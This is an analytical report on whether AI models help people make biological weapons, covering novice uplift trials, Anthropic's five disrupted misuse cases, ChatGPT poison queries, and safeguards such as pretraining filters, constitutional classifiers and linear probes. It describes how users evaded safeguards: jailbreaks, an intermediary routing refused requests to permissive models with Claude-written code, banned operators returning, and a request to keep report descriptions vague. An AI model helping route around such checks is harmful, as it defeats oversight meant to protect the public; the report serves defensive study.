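Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

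The trial had so few successes because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Given the internet-only group's low success rate, a trial of this size would have only about a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference even if AI doubled the odds of success.

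The researchers later combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. For a typical task of this kind, AI multiplies the chance of success by an estimated 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 novices in a large group would succeed without AI, the interval means that anywhere from 74 to 262 could plausibly succeed with it. That range includes both 100 and 200, so the trial doesn't show that AI helps, but it also doesn't rule out that AI doubles the number who succeed.

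The best guess is that AI helped a little, and the model gives about an 85 per cent probability that it helped at all. This evidence is weaker than the main result would have been, because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial. But effects much larger than 2.6 times look unlikely, which seriously weakens the claim that the exam scores prove mid-2025 models could turn a novice into a competent virologist.

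The chat logs suggest why AI helped less than those scores implied. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Forty per cent never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

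Real weapons work would be harder than the trial, because it would also require setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials and combining the tasks into one project. The trial probably understated how useful AI is, because participants couldn't study between sessions and models have improved a great deal since August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial, and AI companies have an interest in a reassuring result. That is a smaller concern than it would be for most studies, because the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and assessed the samples blind.

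### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, looks more favourable to AI. The laboratory had been testing GPT-4o on biological tasks since July 2024, according to Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*. In the pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. Five had the internet and ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

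Three of the five participants with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would happen by chance about one time in four. The paper reports four successes with AI and three without after a second attempt, but its description of the attempts gives only two without, so the final comparison is uncertain. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden part of any difference between the groups.

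The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people worked. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 version didn't have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers argue that because studies like this will usually be too small for statistical significance, they should concentrate on how AI helps or hinders people. Such observations are valuable, but the most important disagreement is about the size of the effect, which only larger trials can measure.

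### The developers' own trials

AI companies mostly test whether people can write a better plan with AI, without asking them to carry it out. In 2024 OpenAI ran such a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. With AI, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. A RAND exercise published the same year also found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI.

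Anthropic's results have become more worrying over time. In early 2025, novices did somewhat better with Claude than without it, but even their best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. A few months later, Claude Opus 4 produced a larger gain in a similar trial, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release it with stronger safeguards. Zhang and colleagues point out that some earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants.

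More recent trials have tested people with advanced training. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 raised the scores of biologists with doctorates on a written virology task by a factor of 1.97. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists at this level averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet only. The difference was statistically significant, but the evaluators judged no plan fully workable. Because the models, tasks and participants all changed between trials, the results can't show exactly how fast the danger is growing. They suggest that AI now helps with planning enough for the effect to show up in fairly small trials.

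In June 2026 Anthropic went further, writing in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic was describing people who can already obtain equipment and skilled help, not novices. It also judged that the model had not reached its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both conclusions can be true because a model could save a capable group a lot of time on known weapons without enabling it to create new ones.

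Outsiders can't fully check these findings, because companies withhold the tasks and the plans for security reasons. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to play down the danger, though it may also want to seem careful or advertise the model's abilities. Anthropic's statement is still significant evidence, because admitting that its own product could help attackers makes the product harder to sell and regulation more likely.

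### Whether hands-on skill is still the barrier

Many experts believe that the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is a lack of tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses historical evidence to argue that even state programmes with money and trained scientists struggled to make a process work again after moving it to another laboratory. If this is right, perfect written instructions from a chatbot would still leave most of the difficulty in place. The Los Alamos researchers likewise think that an untrained person usually lacks skill more than knowledge.

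In *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite people who did complex technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made explosives for his 2011 attack. They also argue that scientists now document many biological procedures in enough detail for others to follow. They report that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure, including practical advice of the kind that supposedly can't be put into words.

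Brent and McKelvey's case is weakest in the step from instructions to results. Making explosives is different from keeping cells and viruses alive, and an expert's judgement that instructions are accurate doesn't show that a novice could follow them. In the Boston trial, the novices had better models than the three Brent and McKelvey tested, but only about 5 per cent completed the core tasks.

But the same trial also gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing human cells to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. They did much worse at assembling DNA, in large part because they had trouble choosing the right materials. That choice depends on knowledge, and the models often gave the wrong answer. The trial suggests that some practical skills are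 easier to learn than experts thought, and that AI failed to help partly because its answers were wrong.

This makes the result less reassuring about newer models. To the extent that novices failed because of bad advice rather than poor manual skill, more accurate models could raise their success rate, and GPT-5.5 already outperforms typical experts on some computer tasks that involve designing DNA. On the other hand, the popularity of YouTube suggests that people learn some skills best by watching others. Videos are available to everyone, so they weaken the barrier without adding to AI's uplift.

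Neither side has evidence about the most difficult stages of real weapons work, because no ethical trial can reproduce them. Success with low-risk cells in a well-equipped laboratory doesn't show that a novice could manage those stages, but it is evidence against treating tacit knowledge as one fixed barrier, since some of the skills are clearly harder to learn than others.

### Novices or trained people

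Critics also object that these trials test the wrong people. A novice may fail even with a lot of help, while a trained biologist could need only a little, because they can ask precise questions, recognise bad answers and carry out good ones, and may already have access to a laboratory. After about 22 hours of conversation with GPT-5.5, SecureBio's experts thought that its tendency to withhold practical detail probably limited its value to novices, but that its high-level advice could still help experienced people. In one conversation, it proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study scientists had carried out but not yet published.

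The usual reply is that novices are far more numerous. Which group adds more danger depends on how many people in each would try, and on how much AI changes their chance of success. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises a novice's chance from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and a trained person's from 5 to 10 per cent. AI triples the novice's chance and only doubles the trained person's, but the increase is 0.2 percentage points for the novice and 5 for the trained person. Helping one trained attacker therefore adds as much danger as helping 25 novices. Novices are the greater concern if would-be attackers without training outnumber trained ones by more than 25 to 1.

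Testing trained people would also make trials more informative, because more of them would succeed. In Boston's internet-only group, 6.6 per cent succeeded. A trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from that rate to 9.9 per cent. If 40 per cent of trained people succeeded without AI, a trial would need about 95 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the same proportional rise, to 60 per cent.

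No group appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares trained people with and without AI, or one that tests novices with any 2026 model. The closest evidence on trained people comes from work such as a 2025 OpenAI project, in which a model suggested improvements to a standard laboratory procedure and scientists tested them. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial as models improve, and that the method could be extended to doctoral students. The most useful next step would be a trial that gave current models to both novices and trained biologists, with harmless tasks and more than eight weeks to complete them.

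## Recorded attempts at biological misuse

Some trained biologists already use AI for work that could also help make a weapon. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. It describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Much of it was hacking, fraud and surveillance, but five cases involved biology. Anthropic believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before. It chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show what misuse usually looks like.

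### Five cases at Anthropic

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could have made it more dangerous. They appeared to be civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic says the classifier blocked every related exchange.

Anthropic traced the request to an intermediary service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and the service disguised where their messages came from. Its developers saw Claude's refusals as a nuisance for their customers, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model.

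Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The service then began sending biology requests to more permissive models, and its developer wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer presented the job as a way to handle excessive refusals.

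The virus research also continued. Although the classifier had blocked the original request, Claude later helped edit some of the documents the research produced. Anthropic infers from these documents that the scientists had done more than apply for funding. Anthropic gives no estimate of how much Claude contributed. Editing probably does little to improve a virologist's laboratory skills, and Anthropic can't measure what the scientists got from the other models.

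In the second case, a researcher affiliated with a credible institution spent several weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Over thousands of messages, Claude helped with study design, data analysis, interpretation and editing. The project was at a very early stage, but Anthropic thinks the research group probably had samples of the virus. All the conversations took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says the researcher had no better option because its classifiers block such work on stronger models. That is plausible, but Anthropic describes no failed attempt by the researcher to use a stronger model, and people also choose small models because they are cheap.

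Anthropic estimates Claude's contribution only in this case. It describes the help as mainly clerical and much less than a more capable model could have given. "Clerical" seems to understate help with designing studies, but the two models do perform far below expert level in biology.

The third case involved a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5. A different intermediary served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom wanted a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Claude wrote the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The application described a state-linked laboratory with high-containment facilities. The classifiers let the request through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Anthropic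 doesn't estimate how much Claude helped in this case either. A laboratory that already handles such viruses can write its own applications, so Claude saved it time, but it is unclear whether Claude also gave it a good idea that it would not have had.

The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal toxins and a program for designing new variants, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other drugs. Another redesigned several toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep some descriptions in progress reports vague. The classifier let nearly all of this through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were trained and working on new compounds. The company banned both accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from countries it doesn't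 serve. It doesn't estimate how much Claude contributed in either case.

Anthropic's classifiers stopped the first of the five requests and may have limited Claude's help with the second. In the other three cases, Claude did most or all of what the users asked, and the bans came afterwards. Some coverage gave the safeguards more credit. For example, Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked five concerning chats.

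### Vaccine research or weapons research

Anthropic says it is not claiming that any of these scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the first project into a weapon, but that such research at a military institution is concerning (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Armies also have a good reason to study mosquito-borne diseases, since their soldiers catch them.

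The users' secrecy is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it looks. Anyone who wants to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it has to hide their location, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. Sending refused requests to another model is slightly more suspicious, but a virologist with a harmless project might do the same. The instruction to keep descriptions vague is harder to explain innocently, though scientists sometimes withhold details from rivals, and the researcher may have been following a state programme's secrecy rules.

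Asking the scientists might not reveal a project's purpose either. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist can therefore describe a project honestly to Claude and still be wrong about what it is for.

Some biologists think Anthropic made too much of the cases. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal Science that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology, as reported in Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* ("Can AI help create biological weapons?"). Researchers often study changes that have already occurred in nature, which helps them understand how a virus spreads and how to treat it. Anthropic's own figures partly support this view. The company found about 35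 research projects in 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, and most were ordinary civilian science.

Two outside experts who read the report before publication took it more seriously. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense now at the Council on Strategic Risks, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases were real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors are covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Weber's description goes well beyond what Anthropic claims. He may be right about one or more of the projects, but Anthropic hasn't published evidence that establishes this.

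Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that scientists connected to states of concern routinely get around its restrictions to use Claude for dual-use research, but not as a sign that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

People like these already have training and in some cases access to laboratories and viruses, so trials with novices are a poor guide to how much AI could help them. None of the five cases involved Mythos 5, the model that Anthropic says could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

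### Questions about poisons and weapons to ChatGPT

OpenAI received much less specialised requests. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. According to Pearl's summary of the article, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies and researchers who study biological weapons. Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, dates them from that summer onward.

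Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations. People familiar with the review said the experts judged some answers "deadly accurate". Some users received step-by-step instructions that employees said a high-school biology student could follow.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. It said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information. It banned the users but did not notify the police. OpenAI's stated rule is to report conversations that show an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. US law doesn't generally require AI companies to report such requests. People also sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

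The Journal's account also raises doubts about how OpenAI weighed the risk. In summer 2025, the company internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding worrying answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT gave instructions for making poisons.

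Hundreds of users are a very small share of ChatGPT's total, since 500 would be fewer than one in a million of its weekly users. These users may also have had very different reasons for asking. Someone who asks about poison could be a crime writer, a would-be murderer or a person thinking of suicide, who needs a crisis line more than a ban.

The experts' verdict is worrying evidence about OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, because the model gave answers it should have refused, but it is weaker evidence about the danger of an attack. "Some" could mean three answers or 200, and the published summaries don't give the number of requests ChatGPT refused. Accurate instructions also don't guarantee success, as the novices in the Boston trial found, though this is less reassuring for poisons, which can be much simpler to make than a virus. The Decoder notes that whether chatbots add new risk or only make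 existing information easier to find is still an open question.

Banning users without reporting them may also achieve little. The operator in Anthropic's first case regained access within days, and a person banned by OpenAI can ask another company's chatbot the same question. Reporting every suspicious conversation would overwhelm the police with reports about novelists and students, but reporting only imminent threats could miss someone who is months away from acting. Companies currently decide for themselves what to report. US congressman Greg Casar, quoted by Common Dreams, complained that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

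### What company records leave out

Nobody knows what share of such projects Anthropic catches. Five cases could represent ten projects if it catches half of them, or 500 if it catches 1 per cent. The cases that a company catches also differ from those it misses. Anthropic thinks that people who state a harmful purpose openly are often unsophisticated, while more capable people can make each request look like ordinary science. In the first case, the intermediary's arrangement kept the content of its traffic out of Anthropic's records. The records could also exaggerate the problem, if Andersen is right that the experiments were basic research.

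They leave out open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Pearl points out that people can remove such a model's tendency to refuse, and no developer sees what they ask it afterwards. Anthropic also warns that rival companies have trained models on large numbers of Claude's answers. In its own research, Anthropic found that this training could pass on dangerous biological ability even when the answers contained little biology, and that it did not pass on Claude's safeguards. A developer that bans more users may therefore see fewer attempts because those users have moved to other models.

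Outsiders also can't check most of what Anthropic says. It withholds the names of the institutions, the countries and many scientific details, partly because exposing scientists who may be innocent could harm them. That is a good reason, but readers therefore can't judge whether an experiment was routine. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, which is different from examining the conversations behind it.

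Critics had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's earlier report on a Chinese hacking campaign. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* argues that the lack of detail made the company's claims hard to evaluate fully. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls below Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but criticises the company for not asking a third party to verify this. An independent body with access to the conversations could check both kinds of claim without publishing anything dangerous.

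Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the five cases, because it argues that they show the need for its own policy of reserving advanced biological help for verified users. But publishing them meant admitting that Claude had helped with work the company finds worrying, and that a banned operator had returned. A company concerned only with its image would probably have omitted this. The account of ChatGPT has a different weakness, because much of it comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have disagreed with OpenAI's decisions.

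### Attacks that relied on AI

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that relied on AI. The closest reported case is an alleged plot in India. According to Inc., authorities arrested a doctor in 2025 before any attack, accused him of planning to use a toxin in crowded places, and recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. That history may show what he wanted to know, but not that he needed ChatGPT to find it out, especially since he had medical training.

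At least one expert has also carried out a demonstration. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help with a pathogen that could cause mass casualties, and a colleague took the unassembled components to a meeting about biological risks, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The demonstration was a warning to the White House about what a skilled person could obtain, but it can't show how much ChatGPT added to what Esvelt already knew.

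Violent groups use chatbots for purposes other than biology. Pearl describes a report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, got advice from a chatbot on modifying motorcycles for an attack, and adds that a good book would probably have helped them as much. Their willingness to ask chatbots for help makes it more likely that some group will try to get help with biology.

The lack of a known attack so far is mildly reassuring, but biological attacks were rare before chatbots too. If AI-assisted attacks happened on average once every ten years, there would be about a 74 per cent chance of seeing none in the first three years.

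## Safeguards against help with biological weapons

AI companies reserve strong safeguards against biological misuse for models that reach a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised more protection. They do this because strong safeguards cost money and block some legitimate science.

### When strong safeguards apply

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice with some basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold (for "chemical and biological") is similar, and its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. One of Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" also concerns help for novices.

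All three companies' models came close to these thresholds in 2025, according to company statements quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached its High threshold. Google wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's threshold within months.

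None of them claimed to have shown that a novice could succeed. Waiting for proof would be a bad policy, because nobody can safely collect it. Acting early means some researchers lose useful help from a model that might have been harmless.

Anthropic's newest models don't fit neatly into this scheme. One threshold concerns novices and the other concerns novel weapons, so neither covers a trained group that wants to make a known weapon faster. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 but could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It therefore restricts far more biology for Mythos 5 than it did for Opus 4, and IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 has the same expanded restrictions.

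Companies also set their own thresholds, judge their own models and can revise those judgments, as OpenAI reportedly did when it lowered GPT-5's rating. In a policy paper from June, Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments require large developers to publish a safety framework, certify each year that they follow it, and let an independent evaluator examine their risk assessments. The rules would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would leave out most makers of specialised biological design tools, although these tools can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense.

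### Removing dangerous texts before training

A developer can remove dangerous texts from a model's pre-training data so that the model never learns what they contain. Some leading developers have said they do this, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed or how well the removal worked.

O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, published a test of the idea. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To build the filter, it used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents about dual-use biology. The stricter version of the filter removed any training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

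Such a crude rule also removes harmless documents about biology. In the gentler version, a small classifier was used to recheck the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restore some, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. The filtering in both versions took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to dangerous biology but not dangerous in themselves. A model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The team therefore dropped questions whose answers other models could guess without seeing the question, and created a harder version in which the model never saw the answers side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of ability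 on subjects other than biology.

The filter's main advantage is that its effect is hard to undo by retraining. Earlier researchers had tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge after pre-training, but a few hundred steps of further training could consistently restore it. Models trained on the filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. They also still lacked the knowledge after retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which quickly undid the main alternative to filtering. But each retraining run took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a well-funded group could afford to continue for much longer.

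The filter fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the right abstract, so they could still use information they hadn't learned in training. An agent that can search the web might therefore find and use what the filter removed. The team argues that such an agent would add little, since a person could use the search engine too. That is reasonable for a single fact, but an agent might also combine 20 papers and work out which one explains a failed experiment.

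A second method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal processing. This did stop models from using the abstracts, and it worked well alongside filtering. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

A model's ability to use supplied text could be an advantage if the model runs only on the developer's computers. The developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users.

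The results may not carry over to the strongest models. A model trained with hundreds of times more computing power might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. WMDP-Bio also tests recall more than the ability to give practical help. Anthropic also found that models can pick up dangerous biological ability from another model's answers, even when those answers contain little biology. A filter that looks for biological terms would let most of those answers through.

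### Refusals and general answers

Developers also train models to recognise dangerous requests and decline them. Sometimes a partial answer is better than a refusal. If a student asks why some viruses spread through the air, the model can explain the principle and leave out anything that would help someone change a virus. OpenAI says it trains its models to "safely handle dual-use biological requests", according to *Artificial intelligence*, The Irish Times' reprint of a Financial Times article.

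General answers let an AI help students and nurses without treating them as suspects. They also protect against the novices described in the lower thresholds, who can do little with a principle if they have no procedure. They protect less well against a trained biologist, who can work out the procedure and may want only the idea.

The model still has the knowledge after this training, so a jailbreak can bring it out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which a Claude model with no other protection refused only 14 per cent of jailbreak attempts, which were designed to get past its training. Models refuse harmful requests made without a jailbreak much more often, but people who seriously want a weapon are also the most likely to try one.

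### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic's answer to jailbreaks was to add separate classifiers that check what goes into the model and what comes out. To train a classifier, a developer needs many thousands of examples of dangerous and harmless conversations, and real dangerous ones are rare. Sharma's team at Anthropic had language models write them:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the classifier should allow or block. In the chemical version, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and obtaining restricted chemicals is not.
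2. A model that has learned to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests of each kind, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other programs translate and reword these examples and disguise some of them as jailbreaks, so that the classifier doesn't learn to depend on particular phrases.
4. The developer trains the classifiers on the results, and adds a large supply of harmless text so that they don't learn to block everything scientific.

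One classifier checked the user's message, and another scored the answer after every token and could stop it partway through a sentence. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

With these classifiers, the model refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data. The result is for chemical weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about biological ones. On real traffic, the system refused an extra 0.38 per cent of requests and made the model 23.7 per cent more expensive to run. Both increases were high for a product with millions of users who would never ask about weapons.

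### One dangerous conversation in a million

Even a very accurate classifier flags mostly harmless people when the danger is rare. Suppose that one conversation in a million is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100 million conversations, 100 are dangerous, and the classifier catches 99 of them. But it also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 99,999,900, which is about 100,000. There are therefore about 1,010 false positives for each dangerous conversation it catches, and the chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous is

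99 / (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%.

Suppose a slower, more careful check then examines only the flagged conversations. It identifies 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and clears 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmless for each dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 99 | 100,000 | 1,010 |
| Both checks | 94 | 1,000 | 11 |

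The second check wrongly clears five real cases but removes 99,000 false positives. Because it reads only one conversation in 1,000, the company can afford to use a much larger model for it. If a person then spent ten minutes on each remaining case, the review would take about 180 hours, compared with nearly 16,700 hours after the first check alone.

The example assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag conversations for containing the word "anthrax", the second will repeat many of the first one's errors. If the second check cleared only 90 per cent of the harmless conversations that the first had flagged, for instance, there would still be more than 100 false positives for each dangerous conversation.

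A company's response to a flag should depend on how many harmless users are flagged for each dangerous one. A refusal wastes a little of a harmless user's time, so refusing 1,000 of them might be acceptable if it stops one person who wants to cause an epidemic. Banning or reporting 1,000 harmless people would be much harder to defend.

### The two-stage classifier of 2026

Anthropic's newer system works in a similar way. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the check on messages with a classifier that reads the question and the answer together, because some answers make sense only next to the question. The new classifier was harder to get past but needed 50 per cent more computation than the older design. The team then added a check that runs before it and uses less computation.

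In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. If *a* is the list of those numbers at one token, the probe's score is

z = w · a + b,

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A higher score means that the conversation looks more dangerous. For a mid-sized open-weight model, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

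Training a probe to score unfinished answers is hard because each training example has only one label for the whole conversation. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would teach the probe to rate that paragraph as 50 per cent dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the places the probe scored as most dangerous, which let it rate the shared opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single alarming word wouldn't trigger the probe.

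When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

For example, a probe score of 2 corresponds to an 88 per cent probability of danger. If the classifier scores the same conversation at −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a probability of about 33 per cent. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

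Cunningham and colleagues report these costs for the successive designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

For the last row, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 1 query in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent. The paper compares this with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but most of that improvement didn't come from the new design, since the team's rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent. The saving in computing is more impressive, because if the older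 design added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1 per cent.

The probe alone missed about 1.4 per cent of roughly 7,000 stored exchanges from past jailbreak attempts. Because a real attacker can change tactics after each refusal, Anthropic also paid people to attack the full system for more than 1,700 hours.

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent still means many false positives. If one query in a million is dangerous, the system refuses about 500 harmless queries for each dangerous one, even if it catches every dangerous one. Some of those 500 will be dual-use questions that Anthropic means to block, so the company would not consider all of them mistakes.

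### How much biology to block

Anthropic blocked much more in its strongest models. It released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, and admitted at the time that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. When the classifier is triggered, the user gets an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block in August. Staff rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, asked experts to comment on it, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test or help a doctor with a clinical question. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Fable 5 was unusable for most professional drug research.

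Anthropic defends the broad block by arguing that a dangerous experiment can look the same as a useful one. People who make live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on parts of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A classifier often can't determine from the request alone what the result is for. Anthropic also argues that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who don't need it for biology.

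That is a fair defence of a temporary measure, but the measure mostly hinders people trying to cure diseases. Passing the work to Opus 5 doesn't make it harmless either, since Opus 5 wrote the grant application on the smallpox family of viruses. Anthropic also doesn't say how many dangerous requests the narrower classifier misses, so outsiders can't fully judge the trade-off.

### Reviewing accounts and vetting biologists

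A company can learn more from an account's history than from one conversation. Suppose reviewers look only at accounts whose users repeatedly bring up the same dangerous virus, and that 1 in 1,000 of these accounts is dangerous rather than 1 in a million. The classifier from the earlier example would then flag about one harmless account for each dangerous one, instead of 1,010.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind monitor account behavior and ban some accounts, though a banned user can return under a new identity. After its five cases, Anthropic concluded that safe access to such research would need evidence about the account and the institution behind it, as well as stored conversations that reviewers can search for misuse (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

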